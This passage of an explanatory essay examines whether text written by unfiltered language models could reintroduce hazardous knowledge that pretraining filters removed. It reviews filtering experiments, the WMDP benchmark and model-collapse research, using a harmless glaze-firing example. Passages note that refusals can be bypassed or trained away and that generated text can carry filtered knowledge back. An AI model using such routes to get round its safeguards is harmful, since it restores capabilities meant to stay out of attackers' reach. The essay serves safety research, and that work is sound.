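# Does text written by AI models lose the rare details that make knowledge hazardous?

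## Hazard filters, rare knowledge and text written by other models

Large language models learn most of what they know from text, and other language models write a growing share of the text on the web. Some developers remove documents about biological weapons, cyberattacks and similar dangers before training, so that their models never learn what those documents contain. Other developers do not, and their models' writing ends up on web pages that the next developer collects as training data. This writing could bring the removed knowledge back. There is reason to think it mostly doesn't, because generated text tends to lose rare details, and the details that make knowledge hazardous may well be rare. But there are also reasons to doubt this argument.

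### What a pretraining filter does

Pretraining is the long first stage of building a language model. The developer gathers an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. The model learns whatever helps with prediction, including a good deal of chemistry, biology and programming. Later stages teach it to follow instructions and refuse some requests, but learning to refuse doesn't remove the knowledge. Some prompts get past refusals, and anyone with a copy of the parameters can train the model to stop refusing.

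A pretraining filter works earlier, on the training data. A program scores each document, and the developer drops those above some threshold. Filters that need little compute look for telltale words, while those that need more use a classifier, a small model trained to sort documents into harmful and harmless. *Deep Ignorance*, a plain-language account of an experiment by the research group EleutherAI, starts its case for filtering from the intuition that a model is of little use to an attacker if it never learned the dangerous information, even if all its refusals have failed. A filtered model is one trained on the remaining data, and an unfiltered model is one trained on all of it.

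Developers do use such filters. OpenAI's *gpt oss* model card describes a filter for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", which the company reused from its earlier model GPT-4o. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, planning to let anyone download the parameters by early November, it said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material included solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. The previous model had solved 33.3%. Removing the material therefore lowered the score by about a tenth, but the released model still scored more than twice as high as its predecessor. Breaking into software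 probably draws heavily on general programming skill, which hazard filters don't remove. A filter is more likely to remove knowledge that is contained in particular documents.

### How removed knowledge could return

A hypothetical ceramic glaze can serve as a harmless example. The glaze is obscure and comes out right only if the kiln heats at a certain rate to 1,260 °C, holds for ten minutes, cools quickly to 1,080 °C and stays there for three hours while crystals grow. A handful of web pages, all by potters, give this firing schedule, while thousands of others explain what a glaze is and roughly how hot a stoneware kiln gets. The thousands of pages stand for general science, and the schedule stands for hazardous specifics, the particular details that would help someone cause mass harm.

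Suppose a developer wants to keep the schedule out of a model. A filter trained to recognize glaze recipes removes the potters' pages from the training data. But an earlier, unfiltered model was trained on those pages. Somebody asks it for an article on looking after an old kiln, the schedule appears as an illustration in the sixth paragraph, and the article goes online. The filter may let the article through because it is mostly about kiln maintenance, and a filter strict enough to stop it might also remove most of the web's text on ceramics. Such an article is a carrier, meaning text that reintroduces knowledge a developer had removed from a model's training data.

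In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 24% of crawlable web pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and corrected for errors in AI-detection software.

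That figure is a rough upper bound, because it counts pages rather than words and includes human writing that a model only revised. A model that revises a potter's page may well leave every temperature in place. Visokay and colleagues put the share at 27.5% on the least connected sites, which are mostly small businesses, local organizations and personal pages, and at 11.6% on the most connected ones. Obscure craft knowledge would tend to be on the least connected sites, so the growth is fastest in roughly the part of the web where one would look for the glaze.

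### What the hazard test measures

To check whether a filter has worked, researchers need to test the model on the filtered subject, but they can't safely publish questions on how to build a weapon. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) instead uses several thousand four-choice questions on proxy knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Each question tests harmless knowledge that is a precursor to, closely related to or a component of the hazardous knowledge. At least two experts from different organizations checked every question, and the team removed sensitive and export-controlled material.

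The scores support inferences in one direction only. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help an attacker, while a model with a high score may still be unable to combine the pieces into a working sequence. Proxy knowledge also comes largely from published research and is presumably more common in training text than the specifics it stands in for. A filtered model might therefore regain its proxy knowledge from model-written text without regaining the rarer specifics. In the glaze case, a model that had relearned how crystalline glazes work might still lack the detail of three hours at 1,080 °C.

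The format has its own weakness. On the biology questions, always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right, where blind guessing gets 25%.

### Two experiments with filtered training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) reported the 46% figure in *Deep Ignorance*, the paper behind EleutherAI's account and the most thorough public test of a hazard filter. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some on the full data and some on data without documents related to biological threats. Everything else stayed the same, so any difference in the models' knowledge came from the filter.

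Their filter had two stages. The first checked each document against a list of about 6,000 terms that seldom appear outside the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms went straight into the training data, so this stage cleared more than nine in ten documents with very little computation. A classifier could then check the rest and return the harmless ones to the training data. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the list had flagged.

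The unfiltered model scored only about 50% on the ordinary biology test, barely better than always picking the longest answer, so O'Brien and colleagues built two harder versions. One kept only the questions that other models could not guess from the answer options alone. The other never showed the options together and checked which one the model gave the highest probability. The filtered models did no better than chance on this second version. On the multiple-choice version, they scored well below the unfiltered model but a little above chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects held up, and they still lacked the biology knowledge after a good deal of further training on biology papers.

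When the researchers put a relevant abstract into the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it nearly as well as the unfiltered one. The filter had removed knowledge but not the ability to understand it. This is desirable for ordinary biology, but it also means that nothing in a filtered model prevents it from using hazardous text it is given.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. Their filter lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8% (each ±0.4 points). Guessing gives 25%, so the filter cut the model's margin over guessing by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. They had picked a threshold at which no other ability suffered significantly. The unfiltered model scored only slightly above guessing and had little to lose, so the result is weak evidence of how the same filter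 would affect a model that knows the subject well.

Chen and colleagues' classifier results are perhaps more informative here than the headline figure. They had no labelled documents to test the classifiers on, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write answers to hazard questions and to ordinary science questions. The best classifier scored 0.96 on a scale where 1 means that it flags every harmful document and no harmless ones. Yet when they added it as a second step in filtering real data, the hazard score rose slightly instead of falling. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the generated ones. The test result is mildly encouraging about blatant carriers, since the classifiers easily recognised model-written text that answers a hazard question outright, but it doesn't help with the kiln article. Neither team set out to test whether stray model-written text undoes a filter's work.

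### The tail, and how models lose it

Researchers call the many items that each appear very rarely in a body of text its tail. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by three Google researchers (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), reports that a small number of facts appear constantly in web text, while most appear rarely. The survey counts knowledge of archaic crafts and specialized technical traditions as rare, so the glaze schedule is a reasonable example.

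Their survey describes several ways models lose such facts. During training, a fact's average effect on the parameter updates is proportional to how often it occurs, and updates from more common material can overwrite what little the model learned from a rare fact. A model can also score well at prediction by learning what is usually true. Most stoneware firings have no three-hour hold, so a model that always describes the usual firing will rarely be wrong about pottery in general, but it will always omit the hold that this glaze needs.

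More detail is lost when the model writes. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the usual sampling methods discard the least likely ones before choosing. If the model gives the correct temperature a probability of 2% and the ordinary one 70%, the correct figure may never appear, even though the model has partly learned it. According to Badhe and colleagues, training for helpfulness and safety adds to the loss by favouring generic answers and hedges over obscure specifics. Where they discuss lost knowledge, they treat all of this only as a fault, one that makes models unreliable and unfair to poorly documented cultures.

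The resulting under-representation of rare items in model-written text is called tail loss. It's best known from research on model collapse, in which models degrade as they are trained over successive rounds on the output of earlier models. The tails of the original data can then disappear altogether. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse, some of them in conflict, and concluded that several of the best-known collapse scenarios are readily avoidable under realistic conditions. The reassurance about hazardous knowledge depends only on a claim narrower than collapse, that text from an unfiltered model contains fewer of the rare details than the text the model learned from.

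### The four links a carrier needs

For the glaze schedule to get from the potters' pages into a filtered model by way of another model, four things have to happen:

1. An unfiltered model stores the schedule in its parameters.
2. It writes the schedule out, in text that a later developer collects.
3. It gets the schedule right, or close enough that the glaze still works.
4. A later model learns the schedule from text that its filter has let through.

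Suppose unfiltered models produce *N* texts on pottery, a share *q* of them give the schedule, a share *r* of those give it correctly, and a share *s* of the correct ones pass the filter. The later model's training data then contains roughly *N × q × r × s* usable copies. Whether the model learns the schedule depends on how many copies it needs.

Tail loss is supposed to break the chain at the step where the unfiltered model writes the detail out, by making *q* very small in the formula. Some of the mechanisms behind it also act at other steps, since a model may never have stored the schedule properly or may substitute the ordinary temperature. But the reassurance would still apply to an unfiltered model that had stored the schedule accurately, so long as it hardly ever wrote it out.

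There is some evidence that models trained on another model's text do not pick up what that model learned but left out of its text. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) describes training new models, with random starting parameters, on the output of models in which a capability had been suppressed after training. Such suppression is shallow, and a little retraining usually restores the capability. The new models picked up the wanted behaviour but not the suppressed capability, and they relearned that capability about as slowly as models trained on filtered data from the start. The parallel is imperfect because the researchers had deliberately stopped the original models from showing the capability. Nobody has done that to the unfiltered models whose text is on the web, and how often their text includes rare details without being prompted for them is a separate question.

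### An inference seldom argued in print

People seldom argue in writing that generated text is less hazardous because it loses rare details. Researchers who study model collapse mostly worry about the quality of future models, and those who study filters mostly worry about attackers who retrain a model. Arguments for and against the claim therefore have to rely partly on work about other questions.

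Goedecke's blog post *OpenAI's new open-source model is basically Phi-5* comes closest to stating this idea explicitly. One section argues that training on generated text makes models safer because the developer controls what goes into the text and can leave out harmful material, rather than because generated text loses rare details. That argument doesn't apply to text on the web written by other people's models, whose contents no one controls.

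O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise knowledge "arises only from a small subset of training documents". They offer this hypothesis to explain why filters seem to work against scientific knowledge when other teams had found them unreliable against toxic language. Toxicity needs no precise knowledge, so there is no small set of documents to remove. The hypothesis is plausible, and if it is right, model-written text that omits the contents of those few documents would teach little of the knowledge. But because a small subset was enough to teach the knowledge in the first place, a fairly small number of model-written documents that reproduce it accurately might be enough to teach it again.

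## The case that model-written text carries little hazardous detail

A handful of documents may be enough to teach a model hazardous details, but only if the documents contain them. The reassuring argument is that model-written text very seldom does. Each time a model learns from a limited sample, it misses some rare details by chance. Models also tend to give rare text too little probability, and the usual ways of generating text favour common wording even more. Some models trained largely on generated text know very few obscure facts.

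### Collapse over successive rounds

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, distinguish two stages of model collapse. In early collapse, a model starts to lose information about the tail, the rare content in its training data. In late collapse, its output has little variety left and barely resembles the original data. The argument that model-written text carries little hazardous detail depends only on early collapse.

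They attribute collapse to three kinds of error, which build up over the rounds. The main one is statistical error. A finite sample can miss a rare item, and a model can't learn what its sample lacks. Expressivity error arises when a model is too simple for the data, as when someone fits a single bell curve to measurements that cluster around two values. Approximation error comes from the training procedure, which may settle on a poor fit even with unlimited data and a flexible enough model. A more flexible model doesn't reliably help, because it may also copy the noise in its sample more closely.

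Their language experiment used OPT-125m, a small Meta model with 125 million parameters, and wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They first fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on the articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model continue each block for another 64 tokens, and fine-tuned the next model on the continuations. A model that made no errors would have reproduced the articles exactly.

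Each model's score was its perplexity on real Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly it predicts. A score of 34 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. OPT-125m started at 115 and reached 34 after fine-tuning on the real articles. When later rounds used no original text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When every round included a random tenth of the original text, it rose only a little. Over nine rounds, the output drifted toward text that the first model could easily predict, mixed with oddities that it would never have written. A prompt about medieval church towers eventually produced a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails.

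Perplexity averages over all tokens, so these scores don't show how well the models retained rare facts. Shumailov and colleagues also generated the text by five-way beam search, which follows the five most probable continuations at each step and ends with one of the most probable passages overall. This discards rare wording, whereas chatbots usually pick each token at random according to its probability. Some loss still occurs without beam search. In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) ran a similar experiment on the same model with random sampling and no human prompts. After ten rounds without human text, perplexity had risen from 47 to 102, and the training text contained 59% as many different rare words (those outside the thousand most frequent) as at the start.

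### How chance removes rare items

Statistical error is easy to calculate. As before, let *q* be the share of a model's pottery texts that give the glaze schedule, and suppose someone collects *M* of these texts at random. Each text lacks the schedule with probability *1 − q*, so they all lack it with probability *(1 − q)^M*. If *q* is *1/M*, the collection will contain one copy on average, but the chance that it contains none is about 37% for any large *M*. With five expected copies, the chance of having none is below 1%.

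Suppose a second model learns every frequency in this collection exactly and writes *M* texts of its own. The expected number of copies of a schedule in the new collection equals the number in the first, so a schedule that didn't appear in the first can't return. Each copy leaves no copies in the next collection with a probability of 37%, one with 37%, two with 18% and more than two with 8%. Let *L(n)* be the probability that a copy has no descendants left after *n* rounds. A copy has none left after *n+1* rounds only if each of its first-round copies has none left *n* rounds later, which for large *M* gives *L(n+1) = e^(L(n) − 1)*, starting from *L(0) = 0*.

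| Round | Chance that the schedule is gone | Average copies if it survives | Average copies overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 1.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 53% | 2.1 | 1 |
| 3 | 63% | 2.7 | 1 |
| 4 | 69% | 3.2 | 1 |
| 5 | 73% | 3.7 | 1 |

Chance reduces the variety of rare details but not, on average, their quantity. Out of 1,000 equally rare recipes, about 730 would be gone after five rounds, but the other 270 would have nearly four copies each, so the collection would still hold about 1,000 copies in total. According to Shumailov and colleagues, if this goes on long enough, every text becomes the same, and the chance that a given item takes over equals its share of the original data.

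Variety matters when a procedure needs several details that people published separately. If it needs three details, each in a different text and with one expected copy, the chance that all three survive is about 25% after one round and 2% after five. But details on the same page survive or disappear together, as the times and temperatures in the glaze schedule would.

Le tested this chance calculation against actual models. The simplest only counted which words follow which in *On the Origin of Species* or *Moby-Dick*. After twelve rounds in which each model trained only on the previous model's output, they had lost about four in five of their rare words. The calculation, without being adjusted to fit the results, predicted the share remaining in every round to within three percentage points.

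OPT-125m kept 59% of its rare words, compared with the 33% calculated for chance. Le attributes the difference to starting every round from the model's original pretrained parameters, which still held words that had dropped out of the generated text. The chance calculation may better describe a filtered model, whose original parameters would not hold the rare words of the subject its developer had removed, but the unfiltered models that write the carriers do hold those words.

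### What makes rare details scarcer

Chance alone leaves the expected number of copies unchanged, so a strong case for reassurance needs a bias against rare text in particular. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, found such a bias in training itself. Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so they built an artificial language whose sentence probabilities they could calculate. They trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and used its output as the language. They then trained new models on a million of its sentences and compared the probabilities these models gave to another 500,000 with the true probabilities.

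The new models gave most of these sentences too little probability, and the shortfall was larger for rarer sentences. Training on thirty million sentences reduced the shortfall, but the improvement levelled off before it disappeared. The missing probability went to ill-formed text rather than to common sentences. The shortfall was larger when the language was more predictable. Generated text is often more predictable than human writing, so a model trained on it may underestimate the probability of rare sentences even more.

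The result holds for sentences the models had not seen in training. After about five passes over the training sentences, one model gave them almost exactly the right probabilities, whether they were common or rare. The bias might therefore affect a newly worded account of a firing but not a potter's page about the same firing that a model has been trained on several times. A sentence can also be rare because of its wording even when the fact in it is common, so the shortfall may well be smaller for facts than for sentences.

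Developers and users add to the shortfall through the way they sample. A setting called sampling temperature divides the model's raw scores before they are turned into probabilities, and a value below 1 shifts probability from unlikely tokens to likely ones. In the earlier example, the model gives the ordinary firing figure 70% and the correct one 2%, so the ordinary figure is 35 times as likely. A setting of 0.7 makes it about 160 times as likely. Top-p sampling goes further by keeping only the most likely tokens, up to a combined probability of perhaps 90%.

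In *A Tale of Tails*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) describe these two effects as narrowing the tail and cutting it off. They compared text from the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 with the human text it was continuing, and the generated text had less of a tail.

A fact may also be tied to the kind of text the model learned it from. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, point out that if a fact appears only in web forums, the model will assign it a very low probability in a chat. If only potters' forums give the glaze schedule, a model writing a polished article on kilns may never include it. This is perhaps the best reason to expect a small *q*, because it would apply even to a model that had learned the schedule well and sampled without truncation.

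Post-training for helpfulness and safety narrows the output again, because it rewards answers that people or other models prefer. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified version of such selection. Each round keeps only the outputs closest to a preferred ideal and adds them to all the earlier data, including the original human data. Keeping the earlier data would prevent collapse if there were no selection, but with selection, variety still shrinks toward zero. The proof assumes bell-shaped data and selection that goes on indefinitely, so it gives no figure for how much variety a language model loses in one round of post-training.

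Le measured the effect of selection in OPT-125m. When Le kept only the half of each round's output to which the model assigned the highest probability, 5% of the rare words remained after ten rounds, compared with 57% when Le kept a random half. People who decide which generated text to post, and developers who screen web pages for quality, may similarly favor high-probability text.

Even a moderate bias makes loss considerably more likely. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the combined effect halves the expected number of copies in each round. The schedule with one expected copy would then have a 98% chance of being gone after five rounds, instead of 73%, and its average number of copies would be about 0.03.

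### Why more text might not make up for it

The web is enormous, so a great quantity of generated text could compensate for a small *q*. Dohmatob and colleagues show why it might not. In their simplest model, facts have ranks from the most common to the least, and the fact of rank *i* turns up with a probability proportional to *i^(−β)*, where *β* is greater than 1. A learner knows a fact once it has seen it. After *T* examples of human text, the learner's error rate is roughly proportional to *T^(−(β−1)/β)*, so more text always helps. If sampling has removed every fact beyond rank *k*, the error is instead roughly

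*T^(−(β−1)/β) + k^(−(β−1))*

and the second part stays the same however much the learner reads. Take *β* = 1.5 and *k* = 1,000. Leaving constant factors aside, further text stops helping much after about 32,000 examples, and the error rate never drops below about 3%. That remaining 3% consists entirely of rare facts. Even without deliberate truncation, a model that learned from a limited sample has a cutoff of this kind, and each further round adds about as much error again.

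They tested the prediction by fine-tuning Llama 2 on about 2.2 million passages from Wikipedia. The model then rewrote the last quarter of each passage, with top-p sampling at 90% and a temperature of 0.9, and the next model trained on those endings. The first generated set was less useful than human text, and the second was much less useful still. Mixing in 2% human text greatly reduced the damage. They also trained a small model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. It learned the possible divisors in groups, usually in sudden bursts. Models trained only on its output failed to learn some of the divisors that models trained on correct data had learned.

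If hazardous details lay beyond such a cutoff, the amount of model-written text on the web would hardly matter. But the simple model cuts off whole facts, while real sampling cuts off individual tokens, whose probabilities depend on the text before them. A language model writing a general article may never mention the three-hour hold, yet give it a high probability once the text has named the glaze and the second temperature. A more specific prompt could therefore bring out details that the cutoff keeps out of general articles.

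### What happens to facts over repeated training

Counting rare words is a crude way to measure lost knowledge, so Le also tested recall of facts directly. The test used 2,000 fictional people, each living in one of 50 cities. The training text mentioned 200 of the people hundreds of times each, another 800 a few times each and the remaining 1,000 about once each. In each of ten rounds, Le fine-tuned OPT-125m on a mixture of new, true statements and the previous model's output, then asked it where each person lived.

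Models given only true statements placed 55% of the people correctly in the later rounds, compared with 19% for models given 30% true statements and 70% generated text, and 11% for models given 10% true statements. Accuracy on the 200 people mentioned most often barely declined over the ten rounds. A model that knew only those 200 would score 10%, so the models given 10% true statements may have retained little else. The fact test is the clearest sign that repeated copying removes rare facts but keeps common ones.

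These figures come from models that restarted from OPT's original parameters in every round. When each model continued from its predecessor's parameters, it kept the facts it had already learned, added new ones, and scored 65% with 30% true statements. Restarting is closer to what a developer does when training a new model from scratch.

Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, repeatedly trained Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on mixtures of Wikipedia text and continuations the model had written. They tested it on general subjects such as school history and geography. When all the training text was generated, accuracy soon fell toward chance. When a quarter or half was generated, accuracy fell more slowly and the answers stayed fluent. With a quarter generated, the model gave the right answer to one question about Spanish aims in the Americas with 95% probability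 in the fourth round, but a wrong answer with 94% probability in the sixth.

Such facts are fairly common, so the experiment shows general deterioration more than loss of rare details. One result also counts against the claim that model-written text carries little hazardous detail. When Keisha and colleagues used training text about world religions, accuracy on that subject fell about fifteen times more slowly than with general Wikipedia text. Text carrying the glaze schedule would probably be about ceramics, so it would be closer to the condition in which accuracy fell more slowly.

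*Recursive LLM Degradation in Biomedical Question Answering* (2026) reports a comparable decline in a technical field. Over four rounds of training on generated answers, models became less accurate at naming diseases and chemicals than models trained on human data. Their answers tended to get longer and match the reference answers less closely, but did not become similarly more repetitive. Such text would still pass as informative to a reader or a program that collects training data, even though it had lost some of the specific names.

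### Models trained largely on generated text

Commercial models provide a rougher but much larger test. Microsoft has relied heavily on text from other models to train its Phi series, and more so for Phi-4 than for earlier versions. Goedecke argues that this method suits companies that let anyone download a model, because they can't take it back when people begin retraining it to remove its safeguards. Such a company can keep harmful material out of its training data and add as many examples of polite refusal as it likes.

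Goedecke suspects that OpenAI trained gpt-oss, its pair of downloadable models from August 2025, in much the same way. The indirect evidence is that the models seem to have a good deal of scientific knowledge but little knowledge of popular culture, and that Sébastien Bubeck, who led the development of Phi, had moved to OpenAI. Goedecke presents this as a bet based only on public information.

A model that had learned from text without rare details would be expected to know a lot of general science but few particular facts, and the scores of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models fit that pattern. According to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model answered 16.8% of questions correctly without web access on SimpleQA, a test of about four thousand short factual questions. The smaller one answered 6.7% correctly, and OpenAI's o4-mini 23.4%. On a separate test about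 people, the two models scored 29.8% and 15.5%, against 35.6% for o4-mini. But on a set of PhD-level science questions, the larger model scored 80.1%, almost the same as o4-mini's 81.4%, and the smaller one scored 71.5%.

It is also what one would expect of a small model, which is the explanation OpenAI gives. The company chose text with a focus on science, programming and general knowledge, which would exclude a lot of trivia even if people had written every word. The filter for hazardous content could explain some gaps in biology, but hardly ignorance of everyday facts. Because OpenAI has not disclosed how much of the training text was generated, the gpt-oss scores are weak evidence about generated text.

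Phi-4 is better evidence because Microsoft published the mix of data it was trained on. The 14-billion-parameter model's pretraining data was 40% model-generated text, 15% web text rewritten by a model, 15% original web text, 20% code (some of it generated) and 10% books, papers and similar sources. In the "Phi-4 Technical Report", Abdin and colleagues compare the model with others, including GPT-4o, which they describe as its teacher.

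| Model | Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 56.1% | 3.0% |
| Phi-3 (14 billion) | 31.2% | 7.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 (14 billion) | 42.9% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.9% | 9.9% |
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 39.4% |

Phi-4 did better than its teacher on difficult science and far worse on isolated facts. The gap on facts probably comes mostly from size, since Qwen 2.5, which has as many parameters, scored only 5.4% on SimpleQA. Microsoft also trained Phi-4 to avoid inventing answers, and a model that declines uncertain questions will miss some it would otherwise have guessed correctly. The drop from Phi-3 to Phi-4 is stronger evidence because the two models are the same size and have nearly the same design, but their post-training also differed.

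An experiment during Phi-4's development avoids most of these problems. Microsoft trained a 13-billion-parameter model on generated text alone and compared it with Phi-3, which had learned from both web and generated text. The new model scored 12.1 points higher on a programming test and 4.9 points higher on mathematics, but 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. Abdin and colleagues report that models trained only on generated text also made up more information. Because of the shortfall in knowledge, they put more knowledge-heavy web text into the final mixture, although mixtures with more generated text had scored slightly better on average.

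The TriviaQA result is the strongest practical evidence that model-written text carries little hazardous detail. The model was trained on each source of generated text more than twenty times and still fell well short on facts. But Microsoft designed most of that text to teach reasoning, so many facts may be missing because nobody asked for them. The result may not apply to web pages written with chatbots, because people ask for all sorts of things when they write those.

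Much of the model-written text on the web is also human writing that a model has revised, and the Phi-4 experiments gave mixed results on whether this kind of revision preserves facts. When half of the training text was rewritten web pages, the shortfall on TriviaQA shrank from 14.8 points to 7.7, which suggests that rewriting preserves many of the facts in the original. In a shorter test with 7-billion-parameter models, adding rewritten pages to the generated text didn't raise the score, while adding the original pages raised it by about ten points.

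## The case that tail loss gives little protection

The experiments that removed the most rare knowledge were run under conditions that don't hold on the web. Most of them discarded the human text after the first round and repeated the copying about ten times. They also measured text that nobody had requested for a particular purpose. By contrast, a model-written page with the glaze schedule starts when somebody asks an unfiltered model, trained on the potters' own pages, for an article. The article then goes straight onto the web. Each of these differences weakens the reassurance that tail loss offers, though there is a counterargument in each case.

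### What counts as collapse

Researchers who predict model collapse and researchers who dismiss it often mean different things by the word. Schaeffer and colleagues found their eight definitions in 28 papers and grouped them by what gets worse:

- Average error on human text may rise catastrophically, rise at all, or grow without limit as the rounds go on.
- The range of output may change shape. Variety may shrink toward zero, whole categories may vanish or blur together, rare items may disappear, or the model may start producing things that the original data never contained.
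- Additional training data may stop reducing error at the usual rate.

A model can collapse by one definition without collapsing by another. Shumailov and colleagues proved that if someone keeps fitting a bell curve to samples from the previous curve, the average distance from the original curve grows without limit. The curve also loses its tails, but Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the distance grows because the curve's centre wanders, not because the tails disappear. They make a similar complaint about the well-known experiment with OPT-125m and Wikipedia text, where error rose and then levelled off. In their view, the result doesn't meet the definitions of collapse based on lost tails or unlimited error, and counts as collapse only because later models wrote odd text that the first would never have written.

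The reassurance depends only on whether rare details disappear, and average error is a poor guide to that. A model could write worse and worse English while still repeating one schedule correctly. Most of the evidence that model collapse is avoidable is about average error.

### Replacing human text and adding to it

In the experiments with the most dramatic results, each model trained only on its predecessor's output. Nobody builds commercial models that way. Pages written by people stay on the web as generated pages accumulate, and developers collect both to train new models.

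Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two situations directly. They trained small language models, with between 9 and 125 million parameters, on a collection of simple children's stories. In each round the newest model wrote a new collection of the same size. In one condition the new stories replaced the old ones, and in the other the researchers added them to everything collected so far. They then trained a fresh model from scratch. Replacement raised the error in every model they tried, and it did so faster when they sampled at a low temperature. With accumulation, the error stayed level or fell. (OpenAI's models had written the original stories, so "human text" is a loose description here.)

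Accumulation also gives each model more to train on, which might have explained the result. When the researchers tested this by replacing the old stories with larger and larger generated collections, the models still got worse, but more slowly.

Linear regression shows why the old data matter. Suppose someone fits a formula with *d* inputs to *T* noisy examples, uses the formula to generate *T* new noisy examples, and fits again. If the noise has variance *σ²*, the first fit has an average squared error of *E = σ²d/(T − d − 1)*. With replacement, every round adds the same amount again, so the *n*th fit has an error of *n × E*. With accumulation, the newest examples make up only *1/i* of the data in round *i*. Their noise moves the fit *1/i* as far and adds *1/i²* as much squared error. The total is

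*E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)*

which never exceeds *π²/6*, or about 1.64, times *E*. The table gives the error as a multiple of *E*.

| Fits so far | Old data replaced | Replaced by ever larger generated sets | New data added to old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.3 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse or Thrive*, found the same contrast in two statistical problems and in the fine-tuning of language models. Accumulation kept the error stable even as the share of real data fell toward zero. They also tested a middle case, in which all the data accumulated but each model trained on a fixed-size sample of it, and error rose slowly. This may be the most realistic setup, because a developer can't train on the whole web.

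Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that total collapse, in which a model can produce only one thing, is extremely far off. In the simplest mathematical model of repeated sampling, the number of rounds before total collapse is proportional to the number of examples multiplied by the entropy (a measure of variety) of the original data. With about a quadrillion tokens of public text, people could train trillions of models before noticing the collapse begin.

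There is therefore little reason to expect the web's text to degenerate until it is useless to an attacker, but the narrower claim that rare details will be lost holds up better. Schaeffer and colleagues forecast that real tail data will be lost, though they say it is unclear how much or how fast. They also note that, as far as they knew, nobody had worked out how accumulation affects any kind of collapse other than rising average error. An experiment by Gerstgrasser and colleagues suggests that the effects can differ. When they trained image models on accumulating pictures of faces, error rose much more slowly than with replacement, and the generated faces still varied in major respects such as gender, but they no longer seemed to include glasses and accessories.

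Accumulation protects rare knowledge because the original text stays in the training data. When Le's word-counting models trained on a mix that kept every earlier text, the mix had lost no rare words after twelve rounds. But a hazard filter takes out the original text on hazardous subjects, so a model whose developer has removed the potters' pages gets this protection for ceramics in general but not for the glaze.

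Dohmatob and colleagues model this mathematically. Suppose generated text lacks every fact beyond rank *k*, and a share *π* of the training examples is human text. Learning then stalls for roughly *k^β/π* examples before the error starts falling again. With *β* = 1.5, *k* = 1,000 and 1% human text, the stall lasts about three million examples. With no human text it never ends, and a filtered model is in that position on the one subject its developer removed. More generated text doesn't seem to be a good substitute for human text. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) reports that, for models trained on purely generated clinical text, increasing the amount from 5,000 samples per round to as many as 25,000 did little to prevent collapse.

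But the potters' pages are missing only from the filtered developer's data. Developers who don't filter still have them, so each new unfiltered model can learn the schedule from the original source. Le describes knowledge passing between models with a formula that is useful here. If a model holds a share *h* of some set of rare items, and the facts don't change, the next one holds

*φ + (1 − φ) × σ × h*

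where *φ* is the chance that human text supplies an item and *σ* is the chance that copying passes it on. For a filtered model *φ* is zero, which leaves *σ × h*. If *σ* were 75%, ten rounds without human text would reduce the share to about 6%. Unfiltered models never go through those ten rounds, because human text keeps restoring their *h*. The filtered model therefore faces the loss from a single round, however many generations of models have come and gone.

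### The loss in a single round

The amount lost in one round varies considerably between experiments. Le's tests with OPT-125m measure it most directly. After the first copy, the training text still contained 75% of the original variety of rare words, close to the 78% that chance alone would leave. The next nine rounds together removed less than the first, lowering the figure to 59%. Le's more striking results on facts about fictional people are averages over rounds six to ten, so they don't show how much is lost in a single copy.

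Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, derived the loss of variety in a simplified language model. They measured variety in a way that amounts to the chance that two next words, drawn at random after the same preceding words, will differ. If those preceding words occur *n* times in each round's training text, variety after *m* rounds is on average

*V₀ × (1 − 1/n)^m*

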